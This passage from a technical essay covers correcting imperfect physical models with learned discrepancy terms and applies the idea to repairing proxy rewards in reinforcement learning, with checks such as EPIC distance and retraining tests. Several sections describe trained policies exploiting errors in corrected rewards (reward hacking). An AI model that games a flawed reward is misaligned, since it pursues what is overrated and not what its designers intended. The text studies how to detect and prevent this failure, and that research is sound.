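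A low average error can also hide large errors on individual molecules. On a more varied set of about 134,000 molecules, with B3LYP values as the targets, a correction trained on 10,000 molecules cut PM7's average error from 7.2 to 3.0. The error on the molecule that PM7 got most wrong fell only from 86 to 58.

### A simple machine

Statisticians usually treat this kind of correction with Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 model, the scale-plus-offset form introduced earlier:

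$$y = \eta\, f(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \text{noise}$$

Here f is a simulation with inputs x and unknown physical parameters θ, η is a scale factor, and δ is the *discrepancy*, the part of reality that the simulation misses. The discrepancy is usually a Gaussian process with mean zero. The model has to estimate θ and δ from the same measurements, which causes problems even in very simple cases.

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, explains the trouble with a machine that turns effort x into work. An ideal machine would produce βx, where the efficiency β is 0.65. Friction reduces the real output to

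$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

so the machine reaches its ideal efficiency only at very low effort. Suppose an engineer ignores the discrepancy and fits a straight line through the origin. The table shows the estimates of β, with their standard deviations in brackets.

| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
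| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data make the engineer more confident in a wrong estimate of the efficiency. With 91 measurements at efforts from 0.1 to 4, the true efficiency is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. The estimate also depends on which efforts the engineer measured, because friction matters more at high effort. At an effort of 12, the line with a slope of 0.565 predicts 6.8 units of work, while the real machine produces 4.9.

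Ignoring the discrepancy is more harmful in O'Hagan's second example, where an object heats up in a hot medium and cools again as the medium cools. The simulation assumes exponential cooling, which is slightly wrong. Fitted to 91 measurements from the first unit of time, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.2. The prediction's standard deviation is only 1.6, much too small to account for an error of 7.2 in the peak temperature.

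Adding a Gaussian process for δ fixes the predictions inside the measured range, and they improve with more data, but it doesn't recover the efficiency. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reports estimates of 0.535 from 31 measurements and 0.533 from 61, both further from the true value than the straight line's estimate. The data cannot determine the efficiency, because every value of β has a δ that reproduces the machine exactly. Similarly, every proxy reward has a correction that turns it into the true reward.

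The predictions also fail far from the data. With measurements at efforts up to 4, O'Hagan found the prediction at 6 still acceptable, but more measurements in the same range didn't improve it, and predictions got worse at higher efforts. The Gaussian process has no data there, so the prediction returns to the fitted line. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a method that places the Gaussian process inside the physical model. Beyond the training data, its predictions return to the range that seemed plausible before any measurements. That range at least reflects the lack of data, whereas a single fitted line looks as precise at an effort of 12 as at 2.

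### Using prior knowledge about the error

The estimates improve once the engineer adds some knowledge about friction. O'Hagan required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. *Physical Parameter Calibration* reports that the estimates under these constraints were 0.641 and 0.638, close to the true 0.65. The example comes from *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014), which concludes that the true parameters can be learned only with realistic assumptions about the discrepancy, and argues that this holds for physical models in general.

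Rougher knowledge about the discrepancy can also help. *Physical Parameter Calibration* requires the discrepancy to average zero over some range of inputs. The estimated efficiency is 0.574 when that range covers all efforts, and 0.629 when it covers only efforts below 1, where friction hardly matters. The same paper estimates gravity from a falling ball, using a simulation that leaves out air resistance. The simulation fits best with gravity at 7.4 metres per second squared, but the true value in the example is 10. Air resistance is weak while the ball is slow, so the researchers required the discrepancy to average zero over only the first half second. With 61 measurements, the estimate rose to 8.9.

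A Gaussian process can express the same idea gradually. In Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a page of course material on nuclear physics, the expected size of the discrepancy grows as

$$c\,x^r$$

The simulation is equally trustworthy everywhere when r = 0, but when r = 1 the discrepancy is likely to be four times as large at x = 20 as at x = 5.

A model can extrapolate badly even with the true parameter value. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3.0 units of work. Without a correction, the model predicts 3.9 with the true efficiency of 0.65 and 3.4 with the wrong efficiency of 0.565. The wrong value gives a closer prediction because it already accounts for some of the friction. To predict accurately with the true value, the engineer needs a discrepancy term that reaches −0.9 at an effort of 6, but the measurements stop at 4, where the discrepancy is only −0.43. O'Hagan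 therefore says that extrapolation requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves outside the measured range as well as inside it, which he calls "seriously challenging".

### Keeping the correction as small as possible

When many pairs of physical model and correction fit the data equally well, a natural rule is to choose the pair with the smallest correction. APHYNITY, a method introduced in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020), applies this rule to systems that change over time. It writes the rate of change of a state X as a physical part plus a neural network, and solves

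$$\min \|F_{\text{network}}\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dX}{dt} = F_{\text{physics}}(X) + F_{\text{network}}(X)$$

The physical part then explains as much as it can, and the network describes only what is left (*Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting*, 2022). On three classes of physical system, APHYNITY forecast better than an incomplete physical model or a network alone, and about as well as a model with the complete equations. It also identified the physical parameters correctly.

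Under suitable conditions, the rule makes the split unique, but the split isn't always correct. For the simple machine at efforts up to 4, the efficiency that leaves the smallest squared discrepancy is 0.565, the slope of the best-fitting line. The rule fails here because friction looks partly like a lower efficiency, so the fitted efficiency accounts for some of the friction, even though the physical part doesn't include friction. The rule works better when the physical part can't produce anything that resembles the missing effect.

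*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) tests extrapolation on industrial data. A Chinese lithography company heated mirrors used in chip manufacturing and then measured their reflectance, the fraction of light they reflect. The physical model was a short formula for heat damage with two unknown parameters, and it left out effects such as growing surface roughness. Li and Xiong fitted five methods to the measurements taken at 400 degrees or below and used them to predict the measurements above 400, up to 500 degrees.

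| Method | Typical error (root mean square) | Measurements inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan's model | 0.030 | 98% |
| The same, with a discrepancy that can't imitate a small change in the parameters | 0.023 | 60% |
| Parameters that leave the smallest discrepancy | 0.113 | 0% |
| Discrepancy that changes linearly with the parameters | 0.028 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong's method | 0.011 | 100% |

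Precise parameter estimates within the training range did not indicate good extrapolation. The method that aims for the smallest discrepancy gave estimates that looked stable and precise, but its predictions were by far the worst, and none of its intervals contained the measured value. Kennedy and O'Hagan's model hardly narrowed the parameters down but predicted much better, with intervals wide enough to cover nearly every measurement.

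Li and Xiong's own method runs the formula with many parameter values and models how the gap between its predictions and the measurements changes with those values, including curvature that the linear version leaves out. They credit the result to recovering the true parameters. But nobody knows the true parameters of these mirrors, and the simple machine example shows that the right parameter can extrapolate worse than a wrong one. The evidence also comes from a single dataset, which the company altered for confidentiality. All five methods use the physical formula, so the comparison doesn't show how a purely learned model would have performed.

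### Robots that correct physics

TossingBot, a robot arm that picks up objects and throws them into boxes beyond its reach, combines a textbook formula with a learned correction. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019), in *TossingBot*, calculate a release speed from the ballistics of a point mass, and a neural network that sees the objects adds a residual:

$$v = v_{\text{ballistic}} + \delta$$

If the arm releases an object upwards at 45 degrees and v metres per second, with the box level with the release point, the object lands v²/9.8 metres away. Reaching a box 2 metres away requires a speed of 4.4 metres per second, and throwing 10% too fast overshoots it by 42 centimetres. Real objects deviate significantly from the formula. A ping-pong ball slows down in the air, while a screwdriver held near its tip swings outwards and leaves the gripper faster.

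The combination threw more accurately than the formula alone or a network that learned the whole speed. It put 85% of throws into the right box at more than 500 picks an hour, and it worked with new objects and new target locations. The formula accounts for gravity, which acts the same way on every throw, so the network has to learn only the effects of the object and the grip. The network receives the ballistic speed as an input, just as Cao and colleagues' correction receives the proxy's value. Labels take little effort to collect, because the system records where each object lands.

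A throw is over once the object leaves the hand, but a walking robot's errors affect every later step. *ASAP* (2025) corrects a simulator for training humanoid robots. The researchers record a real robot's movements, replay the same actions in the simulator and observe how far the simulated robot drifts from the real one. They then train a network to adjust the actions so that the two agree:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta a_t)$$

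The network's reward has terms for matching the real robot's positions, rotations and velocities, with weights of 0.5 or 1, and a penalty on the size of its adjustment, with a weight of 0.2, which is a form of shrinkage. The team compared the approach with tuning the simulator's physical parameters and with learning a correction to its dynamics. Adjusting the actions is safer than adding a term to the next state because the simulator still computes the result, however badly the network extrapolates. The simulated robot therefore can't pass through the floor unless the simulator itself allows it.

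### Drift in climate models

Errors have much longer to accumulate in a climate simulation. Suppose a patch of unusually warm air loses 5% of its excess heat at each step in reality, but 10% in a coarse model. The right correction adds back 5%. If a learned correction instead adds 12% for excesses larger than any in its training data, the excess grows by 2% per step. The forecast for the next step is off by only 7% of the excess, but after 100 steps the excess is about seven times its original size. A test of single steps could easily miss this. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022), which uses a detailed global simulation to correct a coarse one, warns that a learned correction could make forecasts worse and mislead the people who rely on them. It urges thorough validation before anyone uses such a model.

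One way to avoid runaway feedback is to correct the output after the simulation has finished, so that the correction never changes the next step. Suitable training data is hard to get because weather is chaotic. A coarse simulation and the real atmosphere soon have storms in different places, so a model learns nothing useful from comparing them day by day. *Statistics of extreme events in coarse-scale climate simulations* (2023) solves this by *nudging*, which pulls the coarse simulation weakly towards the observed weather as it runs. This keeps the two close enough to compare, so a network can learn to map the nudged simulation to the observed weather. The researchers used the trained network to predict a decade's weather statistics, including extremes.

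*A probabilistic framework for learning non-intrusive corrections to long-time climate simulations* (Barthel Sorensen and Zepeda-Núñez, 2024) trains such corrections on short periods and applies them to long simulations. On a simplified model of the atmosphere, the method reproduced regional differences and several measures of extreme events better than earlier networks that gave a single answer without an estimate of uncertainty. This tests extrapolation because a long simulation contains rarer weather than a short one. A warmer climate would be a harder test because the conditions that produce the weather would also change.

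A correction to a reward can't avoid feedback in the same way. The policy trains on the corrected reward, so the correction always influences which states the policy visits next.

### What carries over to rewards

The chemistry results support the earlier argument for smooth corrections. A proxy with larger errors can be the better one to correct if its errors are more regular.

The falling ball and the nuclear physics course suggest varying the shrinkage across inputs. The engineer in the factory yard wrote the formula for slow crossings, so it should be trusted more at low speeds. If the expected size of the correction is proportional to speed, it is four times as large at 20 metres per second as at 5, and the squared penalty on a correction of a given size is 16 times weaker at the higher speed. A few labels could then change the reward for fast driving without disturbing the reward for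 slow driving.

A written reward is a less reliable fallback than the equations of ballistics, which hold for a distant box as well as a near one. *Machine Learning, Quantum Mechanics, and Chemical Compound Space* (2015) also notes that Δ-machine learning assumes the fast method and the accurate one rank molecules in much the same order. A proxy that leads to reward hacking violates this assumption at the top of the ranking, which influences the policy most.

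The largest difference is that molecules and mirrors don't respond to the model's errors, while training a policy favours any behaviour that the corrected reward overrates. Suppose there are 10,000 possible behaviours. Their true rewards and the errors in their corrected rewards are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors average zero. A behaviour picked at random is then not overrated on average, but the one with the highest corrected reward is overrated by about 2.7 points. If the standard deviation of the true rewards is 10 points instead, the top behaviour is overrated by only about 0.4 points, because differences in true reward account for most of the ranking.

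This explains why some searches with a corrected model succeed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used their B3LYP correction to find the most stable of the 9,868 rearranged molecules, and an accurate calculation confirmed its predicted energy. The next ten most stable molecules were spread over 9 kcal/mol, and the model's average error was only 0.8 kcal/mol, so errors were unlikely to change which molecule ranked first. The search was also limited to a fixed list of molecules that resembled the training data. In the larger and more varied set, PM7 underestimated one molecule's stability by 86 kcal/mol, and the correction removed only a third of that error. A search for unstable molecules in that set could have picked it by mistake.

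A policy doesn't choose from a fixed list, and training can move its behaviour far from the labelled examples. *ASAP* is the closest of the physical examples to this situation, since a policy trained in a corrected simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's remaining errors. But when such a policy fails on the real robot, sensors record the failure, and the recording becomes new training data. A policy that exploits a corrected reward may produce no such signal until a person judges its behaviour.

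## Checking a corrected reward before and after training on it

Judging a trained policy takes a training run and more labels, so the engineer should start with checks that need neither. Some faults appear only in the trained policy's behaviour and have to be checked for after training.

### Accuracy on held-out labels

The pilot test compared the corrected reward with the proxy on held-out labels. The engineer can repeat this test with the final correction, scoring the pairs that the proxy ranked correctly separately from those it ranked wrongly. Suppose the proxy agrees with the labeller on 80 of 100 pairs and the corrected reward agrees on 85. The correction may be too weak, having fixed five of the proxy's 20 errors and changed nothing else. Or it may be too broad, having fixed 17 errors but spoiled 12 pairs that the proxy had right.

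Wrong labels are concentrated among the pairs where the proxy appears to be wrong. Suppose the proxy misranks ten of 100 pairs, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Nine of the ten misranked pairs then look like errors, but so do nine pairs that the proxy ranks correctly. Even the true reward would agree with only half of these 18 labels, so 50% may be the best possible score on this group. A second labeller can recheck these pairs.

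The test also needs trajectories that were not used for fitting. In the tomato task, the 361 labels in each round of PBRR involve only 38 trajectories, so a random tenth of the pairs would contain almost no trajectories that are absent from the fitting pairs. Setting aside four trajectories from each policy leaves 225 pairs for fitting and 16 for testing. The other 120 pairs each combine a fitting trajectory with a test trajectory, so they have to be left out.

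A good average can hide failures on difficult behaviour. *Position* (2026) compares three robot reward models with human rankings. Their accuracy fell to about 60–65% on tasks such as pouring, and to 52–62% on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. All three still predicted high rewards, so a high predicted reward is poor evidence of success.

Ranking whole trajectories also does not show which steps deserve the reward. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that drops a cup while moving it to a shelf. They trained reward models to give lower scores after such a setback than before it. In their tests, this improved the resulting policies more than training on preferences between whole trajectories did. An engineer can also find moments in held-out drives when something clearly went wrong and check that the corrected reward is low there.

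### The size and location of the correction

Next, the engineer can compare how much the correction and the proxy each vary from step to step. Rescaling fixes a proxy that is too large for a bounded correction to offset, but Cao and colleagues point out that the correction can also outweigh a proxy with a much smaller spread. If the proxy varies by 0.01 points and the correction by 1 point, the result is close to a reward model learned from scratch.

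If the correction g is the output of a tanh, it helps to count the steps where g is near −1 or 1, because new labels hardly change the correction there. The slope of tanh is 1 − g², so at g = 0.99 the training signal that reaches the network is only about 2% as strong as at g = 0.

A large correction can be right. In the yard, the right correction is seven times the proxy's time penalty whenever the car speeds, and zero otherwise. So the engineer should watch the clips with the largest corrections and check whether they share a plausible fault. A large penalty on a slow, careful drive would suggest that the network has learned the wrong feature. Looking at single steps works best, because a bonus and a penalty can cancel over a whole drive.

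### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Part of a correction may be potential shaping, which makes the correction larger without changing the best policy. Suppose a car is always at either a dock or a gate, and the true reward is 1 point for each step it stays at the gate. The table compares two learned rewards with the true one.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward 1 | Learned reward 2 |
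|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dock to gate | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gate to dock | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Stay at the gate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical difference from the true reward (root mean square) | | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| EPIC distance from the true reward | | 0 | 0.58 |

Reward 2 has the smaller typical difference, but training on it produces the wrong behaviour. It adds 3 points each time the car arrives at the gate and never subtracts them, so the car shuttles between dock and gate, averaging 1.5 points per step. Reward 1 subtracts the points when the car leaves, so the car stays at the gate.

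Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed the EPIC distance to ignore both shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward R with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. The first two terms in the brackets compare the average reward for leaving s′ with the average for leaving s, which cancels any shaping. The last term removes a constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of steps, and the distance is

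$$\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71 and opposite ones at 1. (The table weights all four steps equally and uses no discounting.)

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also take into account how actions change the state. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss of true return, and a large distance means that some choice of policies would lose a lot. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated with the loss at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. It was harder to estimate in a simulated robot arm task with continuous states. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, whose real distance is zero, and 1.38 for a random reward. The estimates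 still ranked the rewards sensibly, but they couldn't confirm that two rewards were equivalent.

Both distances are most useful in benchmarks, where the true reward is known. When it isn't known, the engineer can still measure the distance between the proxy and the corrected reward. If this is near zero over a broad sample of steps, the correction has added little except shaping or a change of scale, and the best policy will probably stay the same. The engineer can also compare corrections fitted to different halves of the labels. A large distance between them means that the labels don't yet determine the correction. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are sufficient, as it is with ensembles. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

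### Why a small error can still lead to a bad policy

The checks so far all use a sample of behaviour, and training changes the behaviour. Suppose one kind of state makes up 0.1% of the sample. If the corrected reward is 10 points too high there and exact everywhere else, its average error is only 0.01. But a policy that spends half its time in that state receives an average of 5 undeserved points per step. The average error is 500 times larger because the policy visits the state 500 times as often as it appears in the sample.

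Gleave and colleagues' guarantee for EPIC depends on the same kind of ratio. If D is the EPIC distance, the best policy under the learned reward loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

in true return. Here ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is the largest ratio for any step that the best policy under either reward takes. If the sample leaves out one of those steps, K is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The engineer can't calculate K in advance without knowing both policies.

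Gleave and colleagues showed the danger with a maze reward that matches the true one except near a single spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's behaviour and 0.017 on random movement, where a reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.069. Yet policies trained on the flawed reward had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the preference reward and −5.2 for the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which revealed the fault because the mixed behaviour often went around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

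A reward can also rank everything correctly and still train slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the reward over the outputs that a language model is likely to produce. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

$$(\text{variance})^{-1/3}$$

however accurate the ranking is. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. In the yard, a penalty of 0.31 points per second of speeding puts the slow drive ahead of the fast one by 0.05 points, while the true penalty of 0.7 puts it 2 points ahead. Both rank the pair correctly, but a lead of 0.05 is easy to miss next to the 20 points between reaching the goal and hitting an obstacle.

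Experiments disagree on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies on three simulated robots and a driving task. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models with markedly different accuracy at predicting preferences produced similar policies across 12 tasks with stored data. For language models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor training results, but that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all did about equally well. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts. As in the pilot test, accuracy is mainly useful for ruling out a bad correction.

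### Comparing the trained policy with three baselines

After training, the engineer can compare the new policy with three others. Two of these use labels, and they should use as many as the corrected reward did.

- **The proxy alone.** If its policy is just as good, the correction has achieved nothing.
- **A from-scratch reward model**, with settings tuned as carefully as the correction's. If it does as well, the proxy isn't saving labels.
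- **The correction with a zero proxy.** This keeps the same network and training schedule, so any difference comes from the proxy.

The last two can give different answers if the from-scratch method has an extra exploration phase, as PEBBLE does.

The corrected reward still worked well when Cao and colleagues replaced the proxy with random values, but PBRR failed in the tomato task when its proxy was a random network. The type of randomness may explain some of this difference. Random values largely average out if they are redrawn at each step, but a fixed random network always gives higher rewards to the same squares, which a policy can exploit.

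Without the true reward, people have to judge the policies. They can compare pairs of drives without knowing which policy produced which. If they prefer the corrected policy in 60 of 100 pairs, the true rate plausibly lies between 50% and 69%, so the real preference could be close to even. Results also vary between training runs, so each method needs several runs.

A bad policy may be the fault of the training algorithm rather than the reward. To find out, the engineer can calculate the corrected return of a drive that people clearly prefer to the policy's own. If that drive scores higher than the policy's drives, training has failed to find behaviour that the reward already favours. If it scores lower, the reward is wrong.

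### Labelling the new policy's behaviour

New labels on the trained policy's drives can show whether the corrected reward is accurate in the states that policy visits. If the reward ranked 90% of held-out pairs correctly before training but ranks only 60% of the new pairs correctly, the policy has probably moved into states where the correction is unreliable.

Some drop is normal, because drives from one policy are often similar in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better of two drives only 55% of the time if they are 0.2 points apart, so even the true reward would predict only 55% of choices on such pairs. The engineer should therefore include comparisons with drives from a reference policy or an earlier version of the trained one. After scoring the fresh pairs, the engineer can add them to the training labels, but the next test will need new pairs.

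### Training another policy on the same reward

A policy can behave well even if its reward is unreliable. The policy and the reward change together during reward learning, so the final reward may work only for a policy with the same training history. Gleave and colleagues saw this with two rewards that AIRL had learned from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside the rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, but new policies trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. When using such a reward as a proxy, it is therefore worth training a new policy on it before adding a correction.

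In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found similar failures with rewards learned from preferences. They trained the original policy on a simulated running robot for different lengths of time, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of labels fixed. For each length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. More training made the original policy better but the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, most labelled segments showed good running, whereas with 1 million they showed a wider range of running quality. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward was trained on too few examples of the change from bad running to good, which a new policy has to go through.

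In a second test, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many had returns near zero, because the network gave high rewards to parts of the other room that the labels hardly covered. Averaging five networks removed these failures without changing the original policy's performance, so testing only the original policy would not have revealed the difference. Both tasks have simple rewards and simulated labels. In the second task, longer training did not noticeably increase failures.

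Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the retraining test on PBRR's corrected rewards, using three new seeds per task. The new policies were near-optimal in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. When training continued for more steps than were used during the repair, the pandemic policy improved further and the traffic policy did not get worse, but the glucose policy eventually deteriorated. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

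PBRR may do well on this test partly because, in these three tasks, it restarts training from the reference policy every round instead of continuing to train an old policy. The labels therefore repeatedly cover what a fresh policy does with the latest reward. The proxy may also help by guiding behaviour that the labels don't cover, but the experiment didn't include a reward learned from scratch for comparison.

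The glucose result is a reason to save versions of the policy during a long run and ask people to compare earlier ones with later ones. If the corrected return keeps rising after people stop preferring the later versions, further training is probably exploiting the reward.

### From symptoms to causes

The checks can point to several faults at once, so the engineer should change one thing at a time and then repeat the check that failed.

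| Symptom | Likely causes | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Performance rises and falls from round to round | Small changes in the reward switch the policy between very different behaviours; each round's labels cover only the latest behaviour | Fit to the labels from all rounds; strengthen the shrinkage or average several networks; keep old policies and let people choose between them |
| The correction is saturated, with many steps near its limit | The proxy's scale is too large; labels are unanimous and nothing pulls the correction back; some labels are wrong on obvious pairs | Rescale the proxy or widen the limit; add a squared penalty; recheck the labels that the model fits worst |
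| The corrected reward satisfies the labels, but behaviour doesn't change | The correction is mostly shaping; the better behaviour leads by too little; training never reaches it | Measure the distance between the proxy and the corrected reward; compare the corrected returns of the old and the preferred behaviour; if the preferred one is ahead, train longer or start from a policy that already does it |
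| The reward ranks held-out pairs well, but the policy behaves badly | The policy has left the labelled states; the correction relies on the wrong feature; the totals are right but the rewards for single steps are wrong | Label the new policy's drives against a reference policy; add pairs that separate the suspected features; inspect the steps where the policy earns most of its reward |
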